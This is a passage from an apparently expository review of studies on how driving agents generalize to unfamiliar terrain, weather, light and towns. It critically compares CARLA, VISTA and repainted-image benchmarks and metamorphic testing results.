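The network seems to have relied on the edges of the road. Perot and colleagues highlighted the pixels that most favoured its chosen action, and in varied scenes these followed the road's edges and curves. Road edges were a much better cue than the grass in Pomerleau's work, because they carried over between three very different tracks. But a sand track across sand has hardly any visible edge, so a desert would probably have been a harder test than any of the three.

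In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) developed the agent further and kept two tracks out of training. They write that it could follow unseen tracks at high speed, whereas the 2017 paper claimed success only "to some extent". Neither paper gives a score for the new tracks. Jaritz and colleagues describe them as differing in road layout, so the agent may never have faced a new kind of landscape. Even on the training tracks, it hit something 5.4 times per kilometre at an average of 73 km/h.

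These tracks also differed in grip. The agent crashed often on the snow track. Jaritz and colleagues attribute this to the slippery road, so changing the snow's colour would not have prevented the crashes. They became much rarer at lower speeds.

Jaritz and colleagues also argue that restarting cars at random checkpoints after a crash, instead of always at the beginning, forces the network to generalize because it adds variety. Random restarts raised the share of the track that the cars explored by 32% on snow and 65% in the mountains. The argument is plausible, but they measured exploration on the training tracks, so these figures can't confirm it.

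Li, Cao and Bai (2021), in *A Novel Mountain Driving Unity Simulated Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a mountain road with climbs, descents and S-bends, and trained an agent that had nine distance sensors and no camera. The agent had trouble with the road when its top speed was above 60 km/h. Li and colleagues report only rewards during training, so their experiment doesn't measure generalization. An agent without a camera could still be a useful control. If it and a camera-driven agent both fail in the same unseen valley, colour is unlikely to be the main cause.

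### From simulated meadows to the Mojave Desert

In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Seg*, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in three simulated landscapes (a meadow, a forested valley and a canyon), then tested it on recordings from two unfamiliar real ones in California, the Mojave Desert and the trails of the Arroyo Seco.

Sim2Seg, a method by So and colleagues, uses two networks. The first turns the camera image into a segmentation map, which labels each pixel as tree or bush, ground, sky, rock, road or log. The second plans a path from this map, so colours and textures affect the path only if they cause the first network to mislabel pixels. To train the first network, the researchers collected 200,000 simulated images per landscape, with randomly altered textures, lighting and camera positions, and paired each image with the correct labels.

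They compared Sim2Seg with an agent that trained on the altered images without the labelling step. This simpler approach is domain randomization, training on many deliberately varied appearances so that the agent relies less on any one of them. They also ran a conventional system that used lidar. Each method planned a path towards the place that a human driver had reached about three seconds later. Lower numbers are better:

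| Recording | Method | Angle from the human's path | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arroyo Seco | Random actions | 0.354 | 0.691 |
| Arroyo Seco | Domain randomization | 0.292 | 0.452 |
| Arroyo Seco | Lidar system | 0.070 | 0.653 |
| Arroyo Seco | Sim2Seg | 0.147 | 0.287 |
| Mojave | Random actions | 0.318 | 0.751 |
| Mojave | Domain randomization | 0.305 | 0.501 |
| Mojave | Lidar system | 0.106 | 0.868 |
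| Mojave | Sim2Seg | 0.158 | 0.383 |

In the Mojave, the agent with domain randomization alone followed the human's path hardly better than random actions did, although it ended up nearer the goal. Sim2Seg had about half that agent's angular error, which is fairly good evidence that the labelling step helps in an unfamiliar desert. Sim2Seg finished closer to the goal than the conventional lidar system but strayed further from the human's direction, so the claim that it performs as well depends on the measure.

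All of these numbers are open-loop. The agent also received the position of the goal, so wherever the human drove nearly straight, heading for the goal without using the images would have scored well. The comparison doesn't include a version with the camera covered, which would show how much the images contributed. The agent did drive a real off-road vehicle in the Arroyo Seco, where it steered around a rock, but So and colleagues describe those drives without scoring them.

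Their results are less clear on whether training in more landscapes helps. In the Arroyo Seco, an agent trained only in the meadow did somewhat worse on angle than one trained in more landscapes (0.189 against 0.147). It did slightly better on distance from the goal (0.270 against 0.287), but that difference is well within the variation between training runs. So and colleagues suspect that one landscape was enough because the meadow and the Arroyo Seco are both fairly flat. If they are right, the shape of the land mattered more than its appearance. They ran this comparison only on the Arroyo Seco recordings, though the Mojave would have been a more interesting test.

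The labelling network had two recurring problems, both predictable from the physics of the image. It sometimes mistook shadows for new objects, and it had difficulty with low-contrast scenes, such as those with small shrubs that barely stand out from the ground.

### Off-road tests since 2025

More recent agents drive better off road, but they are tested on terrain closer to what they saw in training. In *TADPO*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a camera-driven agent in a simulated desert, with help from a "teacher" agent that followed a more detailed route. On new routes in the desert, the agent succeeded on 75% of those with steep slopes, 85% of those with obstacles and 67% of those with both. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded on none. These results are strong, but the agent had trained in the same landscape.

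For a real two-tonne vehicle, Wu and colleagues trained a separate agent in a simulated forest and drove it, without further training, in a similar forest near Pittsburgh. It completed an 800 m course at 3.4 m/s and stayed within half a metre of the planned path on average. On a 120 m stretch with randomly placed traffic barrels, it covered an average of 71% of the distance over 12 runs. Moving from simulation to reality greatly changed the appearance of the surroundings and the vehicle dynamics, but the type of landscape stayed the same. The desert and forest simulations both ran in BeamNG, so testing a desert-trained agent in the forest and a forest-trained agent in the desert would have been a natural addition.

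*VLA-R* (2025) does include closed-loop tests in a held-out setting, a densely wooded place where the researchers had collected no training data. The agent controls a small wheeled robot using a single front camera and learned from about two hours of manual driving among trees, stumps, rocks and grass. Dense woodland is closer to a harder version of those scenes than to a new landscape such as a desert. The researchers also collected data and ran tests at different times of year, so a failure among the dense trees could come from the terrain or from a change of season.

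## How much do unfamiliar weather, light and surroundings cost?

On ordinary roads, driving agents' performance has usually dropped far more in an unfamiliar place than in unfamiliar weather, probably mainly because most of these agents had trained in several kinds of weather but in only one place. Darkness can reduce performance as much as a new place does, and two changes together can reduce it much more, or much less, than their separate effects would suggest.

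### New weather and a new town in CARLA

CARLA's settings control cloud, fog, rain, puddles, the light from the sky, and the position and colour of the sun. The first version offered 18 combinations of nine kinds of weather and two times of day, midday and sunset. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used six of them. They trained their agents in Town 1 on clear days, at clear sunsets, in daytime rain and just after daytime rain. They held out Town 2 and two conditions, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset, for testing.

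The imitation agent was compared with two others. One was trained by reinforcement learning over about 12 days of simulated driving. The other, a "modular pipeline", used a neural network to label road, pavement, lane markings and obstacles in the image, then used hand-written rules to plan a path from those labels.

Two later agents took the same test. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CIRL*, first trained an agent to imitate human drivers and then improved it with about 12 hours of reinforcement learning. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, built a larger imitation network called CILRS, which also learned to predict the car's speed from the image. These are the success rates for reaching a destination through empty streets:

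| Agent | Familiar conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | 80% | 94% | 24% | 47% |
| Imitation (2017) | 86% | 84% | 40% | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| CIRL | 93% | 86% | 53% | 68% |
| CILRS | 95% | 96% | 69% | 92% |

The CILRS figures somewhat overstate the agent's typical performance, because Codevilla and colleagues chose the best of five training runs. The agent trained by reinforcement learning alone could hardly drive even in its training conditions, so its drops in performance in unfamiliar ones mean little.

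The other four lost at most 7 points in new weather, and two did better than in their training weather. In the new town, all four lost between 26 and 56 points.

Even these drops understate the effect of the new town, because its routes averaged 360 m, less than half the 770 m average in the familiar town. The distance driven between infractions is a fairer measure. In traffic, the 2017 imitation agent hit a static object every 5.38 km in familiar conditions, every 4.05 km in new weather and every 0.40 km in the new town. It strayed into the opposite lane every 33.4 km in familiar conditions, every 57.3 km in new weather and every 1.12 km in the new town.

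Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data, which covered several weathers but only one town. Driving the same street in sun, in rain and at sunset can teach an agent to ignore changes in weather and light, but training in one town gives it no comparable exposure to different buildings. Their result therefore applies to agents trained in varied weather, and doesn't show how an agent trained only at clear midday would cope with rain.

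The two held-out weathers were also fairly gentle. The modular pipeline's score rose from 80% to 94% in them, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute to its perception network happening to work better there. Weathers in this benchmark are "new" if they were absent from training, whether or not they are difficult.

### When unfamiliar weather seems to help

Every agent in the table did better in a new town with new weather than in a new town alone. CILRS, for example, scored 92% with both changes and 69% with only the new town. Codevilla and colleagues point out that one would expect the combination to be hardest.

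Unfamiliar weather can't make a new town more familiar, so the held-out weathers were probably easier to drive in. Codevilla and colleagues mention that the new town's shadow patterns differ from the training town's. Two of the four training weathers have clear sun, so the new town's buildings cast those shadows, while cloudy weather removes most of them.

This explanation is incomplete. Codevilla and colleagues saw the same reversal on NoCrash, their stricter benchmark, in which any sizeable collision ends the drive as a failure. In the empty new town, CILRS succeeded in 66% of drives in familiar weather and 90% in unfamiliar weather. Both unfamiliar weathers were wet sunsets, which are not obviously easier to drive in than a clear noon.

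The effect of new weather depends on the measure. In traffic, the 2017 imitation agent's success rate rose from 38% in a new town to 42% when the weather was also new, but it hit static objects more often, every 0.28 km instead of every 0.40 km. Collisions did not count as failures, so an agent could hit objects on the way to its destination and still succeed.

Liang and colleagues published separate scores for five weathers, all of them missing from CIRL's training data, and these are more informative than the averages:

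| Weather | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy noon | 92% | 95% |
| Moderate rain at noon | 96% | 52% |
| Cloudy sunset | 96% | 85% |
| Wet, cloudy sunset | 64% | 90% |
| Hard rain at sunset | 56% | 5% |

The new town made little difference under cloud. In hard rain at sunset, CIRL still completed more than half its drives on streets it had trained on, but almost none on new streets. Liang and colleagues say heavy rain makes the road and traffic extremely hard to perceive. The few features an agent can still detect may be enough on a street it has driven many times, but may not be enough on an unfamiliar one.

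The rise from 64% to 90% on wet, cloudy sunsets is harder to explain and may be partly luck. The benchmark's rules specify 25 drives per combination. If each of these figures comes from 25 drives, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, which is far too small to explain the fall from 56% to 5%.

Heavy fog can also cause many failures, even in a familiar place. In *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026), a CILRS agent using an ordinary camera succeeded in 52.4% of drives in heavy fog in the town where it was trained. When an extra program added thermal information to the images, the same network succeeded in 96.5% without retraining, so the fog's effect on the image accounts for most of the failures.

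Codevilla and colleagues also found that dense traffic lowered CILRS's success rate more than a new town and new weather did. In familiar conditions, dense traffic reduced it from 97% to 42%, whereas an empty new town in new weather reduced it only to 90%. When they trained the same network 12 times, changing only the random seed, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. A difference of a few points between two weathers, measured on one trained network, could easily come from the seed.

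### New kinds of road

CARLA's first two towns are both suburban, so moving from one to the other is a fairly mild change of surroundings. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for agents that learn from images by reinforcement learning, includes a larger change in its CARLA driving tasks. The agents trained on highways in one fixed scenario, then drove on narrow roads, in tunnels and around roundabouts. The paper compared eight algorithms across the benchmark, several of them designed to generalize, and every algorithm tested on the new roads did poorly.

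Unlike a change of colour or lighting, a change of road structure also changes which actions are correct. An agent that has only followed gentle highway bends has never needed to turn the wheel as far as a roundabout requires, even if it recognises the roundabout.

The paper contradicts itself about the weather in this test. The main text puts the new roads in hard rain at sunset, but an appendix describes the weather as the same as in training. If the main text is right, the result combines the effects of new roads and one of the worst weather conditions in Liang and colleagues' table.

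A steady score across weather conditions may not mean that an agent can generalize. In the weather tests in *RL-ViGen*, an algorithm called DrQ seemed to perform reasonably well as rain and darkness increased, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had come to choose much the same actions whatever the image showed.

The lidar-based agent in *CORAL* (2026), which uses no camera image, gives some idea of how much unfamiliar roads alone can lower success rates. It trained in one CARLA town, where it succeeded in 99.0% of drives. In seven unfamiliar towns, its success rate was at least 93.0% in four and as low as 68.0% in the other three. Colour and sunlight have little effect on lidar, so these drops of up to 31 percentage points probably come from the layout of the roads.

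A benchmark's single "new town" score reflects the choice of town as much as the agent. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), agents trained in Town 2 had the most trouble with the large highways of Town 4 and the multi-level roads of Town 5.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 studies that used CARLA and still lists generalization across diverse environments as an open problem.

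### Places the agent has driven before

Agents may do worse in a new town partly because they can no longer rely on having memorized the training town. Town 1 has only 2.9 km of road. At an average of 20 km/h, 14 hours of driving would cover all of it almost a hundred times, so the 2017 imitation agent had ample opportunity to learn particular corners and shopfronts.

In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found this kind of memory in recent models tested on real recordings. In the first version of NAVSIM, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. The researchers divided the data again to keep training and test areas apart. They trained one copy of each model on the original training set and another on the new one, then scored both copies on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither copy had trained on those scenes, but the first had often trained on other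 drives past the same spot.

| Model | Trained on original set | Trained on separate areas | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| No sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

The last model plans from the car's own motion and can't recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points roughly measures how much the two training sets differ in other ways. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere, so driving past a place in training improved the model's driving there but hardly anywhere else.

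The loss of a few points on a 100-point scale came mostly from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, often because the planned path left the road.

Removing a whole city from the training data lowered scores more. When Poh and colleagues left out Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. The model without sensors lost 3.3 points. Löwens and colleagues had earlier removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop. They used a harder benchmark with re-rendered scenes in its second stage, and Poh and colleagues did not test whether the drop they found also occurs in re-rendered scenes.

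All these scores are open-loop, so they can't be compared with CARLA's success rates. They suggest that scores in a familiar town partly measure memory and so overstate skill, which would explain some of the drop in a new town.

### Changing one factor at a time

The CARLA tests vary weather and light together, and the town separately. Mallak and Maalouf separate the factors further by testing agents in conditions that differ from training in none, one, two or three of their five factors.

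They ran their agents in VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes that respond to the agent's steering. The images are therefore close to real photographs, but the tests are still closed-loop. Each agent drove 100 episodes in its training condition and 100 in each unfamiliar one, with the same routes and random seeds for every agent in a comparison. The drops below are relative to each agent's score in its training condition:

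| Single change | Drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.15% |
| Day to night | 31.00% |
| Summer to spring | 15.23% |
| Cars to animals | 10.27% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.62% |
| Dry to rain | 6.86% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.63% |

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that light and type of scene are the main weaknesses. Going from day to night reduced performance as much as going from rural to urban scenes, even though it is closer to a purely visual shift.

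The drops also vary greatly with the type of network. An agent that used image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model of images and language, lost only 7.9 points at night.

Rain lowers scores by only 6.86% in this table, but the figure probably has a narrow basis. Mallak and Maalouf list the BLIP-2 agents' scores for each condition, and only one of those tests changes the weather from dry to rain and nothing else. The agent in that test had already trained in town and at night as well as on rural summer days. It scored 93.1%, and the 6.9-point gap to a perfect score almost exactly matches the published drop. A version trained only on rural summer days scored 80.7% on the same rainy urban drives. The town was also new to that version, so rain alone doesn't account for the difference, but 6.86% is clearly not a general estimate of how much rain lowers performance.

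The effect of an unfamiliar season ranges from about 10% to 85%, too wide a range to give a typical figure. The amount of training data may explain part of the range. The only autumn-trained agent that Mallak and Maalouf describe in detail learned from a single recording, while the summer-trained agents learned from as many as 14. If that agent produced the 84.63% result, the result reflects a shortage of data as much as the change to spring.

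The drop in performance also depends on the direction of the change. It was 31.00% from day to night and 67.4% from night to day. This may be because an agent trained at night has never had to ignore the trees, buildings and shadows that appear in daylight.

### Why the costs do not add up

Mallak and Maalouf found that moving from a rural day to an urban night reduced the agent's score by 28.63%, less than the drop from a new scene (31.15%) or darkness (31.00%) alone. If the two separate drops added, the total would be 31.15 + 31.00 = 62.15%. If each change removed its share of the remaining score, the agent would keep 0.6885 × 0.6900 = 0.475 of its score, a drop of 52.5%.

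Other combinations were far worse:

| Changes made together | Drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Summer to winter with snow, cars to animals | about 24.5% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.63% |
| Autumn to summer, day to night | 68.8% |
| Rural to urban, spring to summer, day to night | 72.9% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.02% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.62% |

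Performance suffers most when a new season is combined with darkness, and much less when the time of day stays the same. But the agents in the summer-to-winter row were trained in summer, while those in the worst rows were trained in spring or autumn, so some may have been weaker to begin with.

To explain why an urban night was easier than expected, Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores edges that darkness would otherwise hide. The scores of the BLIP-2 agent trained only on dry, rural summer days make this doubtful as a full explanation:

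| Urban summer test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Dry day, cars | 60.6% |
| Dry day, animals | 63.6% |
| Rainy day, cars | 80.7% |
| Rainy day, animals | 84.8% |
| Dry night, cars | 84.8% |
| Dry night, animals | 86.0% |

Rain helped almost as much as night did, and street lamps can't explain the improvement on a rainy afternoon. Both rain and night remove the sun's hard shadows, which are especially strong between buildings, and this may be why they helped. The rainy and night-time drives may also have followed easier streets, since VISTA works from recordings and those drives probably took different routes from the dry daytime ones. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

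The same two dry daytime urban tests distort the averages for the number of changes. This agent averaged 88.96% with one factor changed, 87.55% with two and 89.82% with three, across five, seven and three test conditions respectively. The two tests count towards the first two averages but not the third. Without them, the averages fall steadily, from about 96% to 92% to 90%.

For the single-frame network without pretrained features, the success rate fell from 100% to 63.3% with one change, 56.28% with two and 49.43% with three. The first change accounted for most of the drop. The smaller later drops may understate the effect of the second and third changes, because a drive that already fails in the dark isn't counted again if rain would also make it fail.

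### What seven seconds can show

Mallak and Maalouf's episodes last 6.7 seconds, so a minute of driving is about nine episodes. If failures came at a constant rate, an agent that passed 93.14% of episodes, the score implied by how much rain lowers performance, would get through a minute without failing 53% of the time (0.9314⁹). At the night-time score of 69%, it would do so less than 4% of the time.

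These figures are rough because real failures cluster at junctions and bends. They still show that a "mild" drop of 7% is a serious fault in an agent that has to drive for an hour. A perfect score in the training condition is also limited evidence of reliability, since 100 episodes amount to about 11 minutes of driving.

The drives are short, and the categories are coarse. "Day" covers both high noon and a low sun shining into the camera, and "rain" covers everything from drizzle to a cloudburst. Scores can vary widely within a single category. In the training town, Liang and colleagues report 96% in moderate rain at noon and 56% in hard rain at sunset. Mallak and Maalouf acknowledge the coarseness and recommend finer, possibly continuous, levels in future work.

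### Weather against place

In both the CARLA studies and the VISTA study, agents drove much worse in an unfamiliar kind of place, but mild rain had little effect on agents whose training was varied.

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they measured different things. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that new weather was easier for agents than a new town, but their benchmark had no night, and the training data included both sunset and rain. Most of Mallak and Maalouf's agents had trained in a single condition, so night was completely new to them, and it reduced their performance as much as a move to town did.

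A change lowers performance only a little when the training data already varied in the same way, and a great deal when that aspect of the scene had always stayed the same, so neither ranking holds for weather and places in general. Varying one aspect of the training data can also help with a change in another. When Mallak and Maalouf added rural night drives to the BLIP-2 agent's training, its success rate in town on a dry day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, although the training data still included no towns.

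The obvious check is to reverse the 2017 design by training an agent in several towns but only one kind of weather. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) comes close, with agents that trained in two CARLA towns under a clear noon sky and drove in two others under the same sky. Testing those agents in rain in their training towns would show whether a change in weather hurts driving more than a change of town when weather never varied in training.

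## Does the look of a scene or its shape cause the failure?

When an agent drives worse in the rain, the rain may not be the cause, because rainy recordings often come from different streets than dry ones. Suppose an agent scores 95 on straight roads and 70 at junctions in any weather. If straight roads make up 80% of the dry recordings but only 40% of the rainy ones, and junctions make up the rest, the agent averages 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 in the dry and 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 in the rain. The 10-point drop comes entirely from the larger share of junctions in the rainy recordings.

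Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *The Constant Eye* that existing evaluations usually mix up weather and place in this way. They instead use a paired test, in which two runs differ only in the property under study. They repaint the camera images of a recorded scene to change how it looks without moving the road or traffic.

### Holding the geometry fixed

Wang and colleagues describe a driving scene by its appearance A and its geometry G, and split the probability of meeting a particular combination into two factors:

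P(A, G) = P(A | G) · P(G)

P(G) is how often a given layout G of road and objects occurs, and P(A | G) is how often a scene with that layout has a given appearance A. Appearance depends on layout. For example, an avenue of trees often has striped shadows, and a tunnel is dark even at noon. Switching from dry recordings to rainy ones usually changes both P(G) and P(A | G). If the same scenes appear in both conditions, G is fixed, so any change in the agent's output comes from A.

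The equation is true of any two properties, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone can change A without changing G, which depends on how good the repainting is. Real weather also changes more than appearance. Deep snow narrows the road, rain reduces the number of pedestrians, and both reduce grip, which the equation leaves out. A test with fixed geometry therefore measures how the look of rain affects an agent, which may be only part of how rain affects its driving.

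### Three planners on repainted scenes

The resulting benchmark, navdream, starts from 2,304 real scenes in NAVSIM. Wang and colleagues used Flux, an image-generating model, to repaint each scene in ten styles: heavy rain, heavy snow, sunrise, sunset, light dust, dappled light, motion blur, digital noise, a vintage photo, and the toy-like look of the CARLA simulator. Each scene has three camera views, so the repainting produced 69,120 images and took about 960 hours of GPU time. They set aside five styles and 40% of the scenes to train one group of comparison models, and the published scores come from the other five styles and the remaining 60% of the scenes.

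They tested three planners, each of which chooses a path in a different way. Latent TransFuser predicts a single path directly. DiffusionDrive starts from noisy versions of 20 typical paths and refines them step by step. GTRS-Dense rates a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. The score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which has two parts:

EPDMS = product of penalty terms × weighted average of quality terms

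The penalty terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. The quality terms cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. Because the penalties multiply the score, a path that leaves the road scores zero even if it is smooth, unless the human driver left the road in the same scene.

The last two columns below follow from the published scores for staying in the drivable area:

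| Planner | EPDMS, original images | EPDMS, repainted | Paths off the road, original | Paths off the road, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 84.5 | 76.0 | 7.6% | 12.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The planners' average scores fell by only 5.0 to 8.5 points, which left them with about 90% or more of their original scores. Wang and colleagues call this a "catastrophic performance collapse", which is too strong for the averages but better describes the dangerous errors. All three planners left the road 1.6 to 1.9 times as often as on the original images, and they lost more than twice as many points on the collision term. Latent TransFuser's path left the road in one scene in eight, up from one in thirteen.

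Difficult situations can lower scores far more than unfamiliar colours, which lowered them by 5 to 9 points. On navhard, a set of harder scenes in NAVSIM, the same three planners scored 25.2, 27.1 and 45.4. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry, because most navhard scenes are synthetic views with traffic that reacts to the car.

The true effect of appearance could be larger than navdream shows. The test is open-loop, so the planner's path doesn't change later images and small errors can't build up. Data about the car's own motion may also help the planners when they process the images poorly.

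The average across the ten styles also doesn't predict how a planner would do in bad weather, because only six of them are kinds of weather or light. Motion blur and digital noise are camera faults that can occur at night, but no real road looks like a vintage photo or a toy. These unrealistic styles can still help test whether a planner depends on colour and texture. None of the ten is a new landscape, so navdream can't show how a planner would do in a desert.

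These conclusions depend on whether Flux left the road and the traffic in place. Wang and colleagues call the deviation negligible and show example images, but they report no measurement of it in the main text. Some indirect evidence that the layout was preserved is that a variant of Latent TransFuser with a different image encoder lost only 0.9 points on the same repainted images. Such a small loss would be very unlikely if the repainting had often moved kerbs or erased cars.

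Some of the lost points may reflect sensible driving, since a driver who slowed down in heavy snow would also lose points on progress. GTRS-Dense lost more on progress (81.8 to 75.9) than on any of the safety terms, and in one repainted scene it planned to stay almost still.

### Metamorphic testing

Nobody drove through the repainted snowstorm, so there is no recording of the right way to drive in it. Software testers often face this problem, and a standard solution is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's answers to related inputs are related as they should be. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, give the example of a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of x can still check that the program gives the same result for x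 and x + 2π. Similarly, if only the weather changes in a driving scene, the steering angle should stay about the same.

"About the same" needs a number. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used this rule for images altered with blur, rain, fog and similar effects:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the angle that the human driver chose, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets how strict the test is. One of the networks, Chauffeur, had an MSE of 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for the car's maximum steering angle of 25°. With λ = 2, the limit on the squared error is 0.12, which allows an error of 8.7°.

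Suppose the human steered 4° to the right and Chauffeur steers 14° to the right once the image shows rain. The error is 10°, or 0.40 on the scale, and its square is 0.16, so Chauffeur breaks the rule. With λ = 3, the limit is 0.18 and the same steering angle passes.

The rule also allows larger errors from less accurate networks, because its tolerance grows with a network's usual error. With λ = 1, the network Rambo, with an MSE of 0.05, may be off by up to 5.6°, while Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, may be off by up to 7.9°.

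A fixed tolerance avoids this problem. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) criticised *DeepTest*'s rain and fog as unrealistic and trained a generative network on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain. It used this network to add snow and rain to highway recordings, then counted the frames in which the change shifted a driving network's steering angle by more than 10°, 20°, 30° or 40°. In snow, the Chauffeur network had 4,839 such frames at 10° and 653 at 40°. Rwightman, which had ranked below Chauffeur in an earlier competition, had 334 and 14. In rain the two were about equal at 10°, with 710 and 656. These counts measure consistency rather than driving quality, so a network that steered without using the camera image would have a count of zero.

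The rule suits steering better than speed. A bend needs roughly the same steering in any weather, but a careful driver takes it more slowly in snow. A rule requiring the same speed would pass an agent that drives as fast on packed snow as on dry asphalt, even though it needs about four times the distance to stop on the snow. It would fail an agent that halved its speed and could stop in about the same distance as on asphalt. For snow, the rule should require a lower speed but set a minimum, so that an agent can't pass by stopping.

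In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to derive rules of this kind from German and Californian traffic law. One rule requires the car to slow down when a dust storm replaces clear weather. Fifteen licensed drivers judged a sample of the results and agreed with the rules in 66% of cases. In one disputed case, a network kept its speed after snow appeared in the scene. This violated the rule, but the drivers thought the speed was reasonable. Liang and colleagues reply that a car should in principle slow down in snow. The right answer depends on how slippery the road is, which a repainted image can't establish.

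### Filters that leave every edge in place

Simple image filters avoid the main weakness of repainting, because many of them can't move anything in the scene. Converting an image to greyscale, for instance, leaves the edge of the road exactly where it was. Lambertenghi and colleagues used 32 types of filter, most of them in closed loop. They trained a small steering network called DAVE-2 in each of two simulators and tested it on ten roads, with each filter at five strengths. Without a filter, it completed every road in both. These are some of the success rates with filters, each from 50 drives:

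| Filter | Udacity simulator | Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Greyscale | 66% | 88% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |

In the Udacity simulator, removing only the colour made the car fail 17 of 50 drives on roads that it had otherwise completed. This is clear evidence that appearance alone can cause failures. However, the size of the effect differs between trained networks. The snow filter caused 35 failures in Udacity and two in Donkey Car, while the contrast filter did more harm in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues think that the two simulators' different vehicle dynamics explain much of the difference.

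Tests of image recognition may miss such failures. The researchers also applied the filters to SegFormer, a network that labels each pixel as road, vehicle and so on. The snow filter lowered the overlap between its labels and the correct ones only from 0.66 to 0.64. SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks, so the results don't conflict, but a good recognition score under a filter is little evidence that a steering network will cope with the same filter.

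Changing the simulator's own weather gave similar results. On a second set of roads in Udacity, DAVE-2 succeeded on 64% in clear weather, 42% in rain, 35% in snow and 14% in fog. The paper also lists 5% for a dark, overcast sky, but this looks like a misprint for 50%, because it reports only seven failures there, fewer than the nine in snow.

To keep the tests fair, the researchers discarded filters, such as large rotations, that could leave even a human unable to choose the right action. They set the maximum strength of each remaining filter just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene themselves. They also excluded generative repainting, partly because it often produced exaggerated textures and colours.

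### Repainting a simulator while the car drives

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used generative models to repaint a simulator's images before the driving agent saw them, and automatically checked the road in the repainted images. The agent saw a desert or a forest, but its commands moved the car in the original simulator, with the original road and physics. The test was therefore closed-loop and held both geometry and grip fixed. Baresi and colleagues left out snowy and rainy roads because the correct steering might change with the grip.

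The researchers compared three ways to alter images. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the pixels of the road and repaints everything else. The third method inpaints the image, then redraws it so that the old and new parts fit together. All three were too slow for live driving, so the researchers trained faster networks to imitate them.

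For the check, another network marked the road in the original and repainted images, and the program discarded the repainted image if the two road shapes matched by less than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check rejected about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and under 1% from plain inpainting.

Human judges agreed on 87 pairs of images and found that the road had changed in 23 of them. The check wrongly passed three of those 23, or 13%. Baresi and colleagues report this as 3% because they count it against all 87 pairs, which understates how often the check misses a changed road. The check also rejected 16 of the 64 pairs in which the road was the same.

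Four lane-keeping networks then drove with each method in nine settings. Adding up the published collisions and departures from the lane gives these totals:

| Method | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 |

The settings in the last column differed most from the training images and caused the most failures with every method. Each column pools three settings, so the table has no separate result for the desert or the forest.

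The number of failures depended as much on the editing method as on the setting. Instruction editing produced 411 of the 600 failures, along with the least realistic images and the most altered roads. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of realism may have misled the agents. The 97 failures with plain inpainting are better evidence that an unfamiliar landscape beside a familiar road can cause a crash, because this method starts from an unchanged road. This evidence is still imperfect, because the faster network that imitates inpainting redraws the whole image, including the road.

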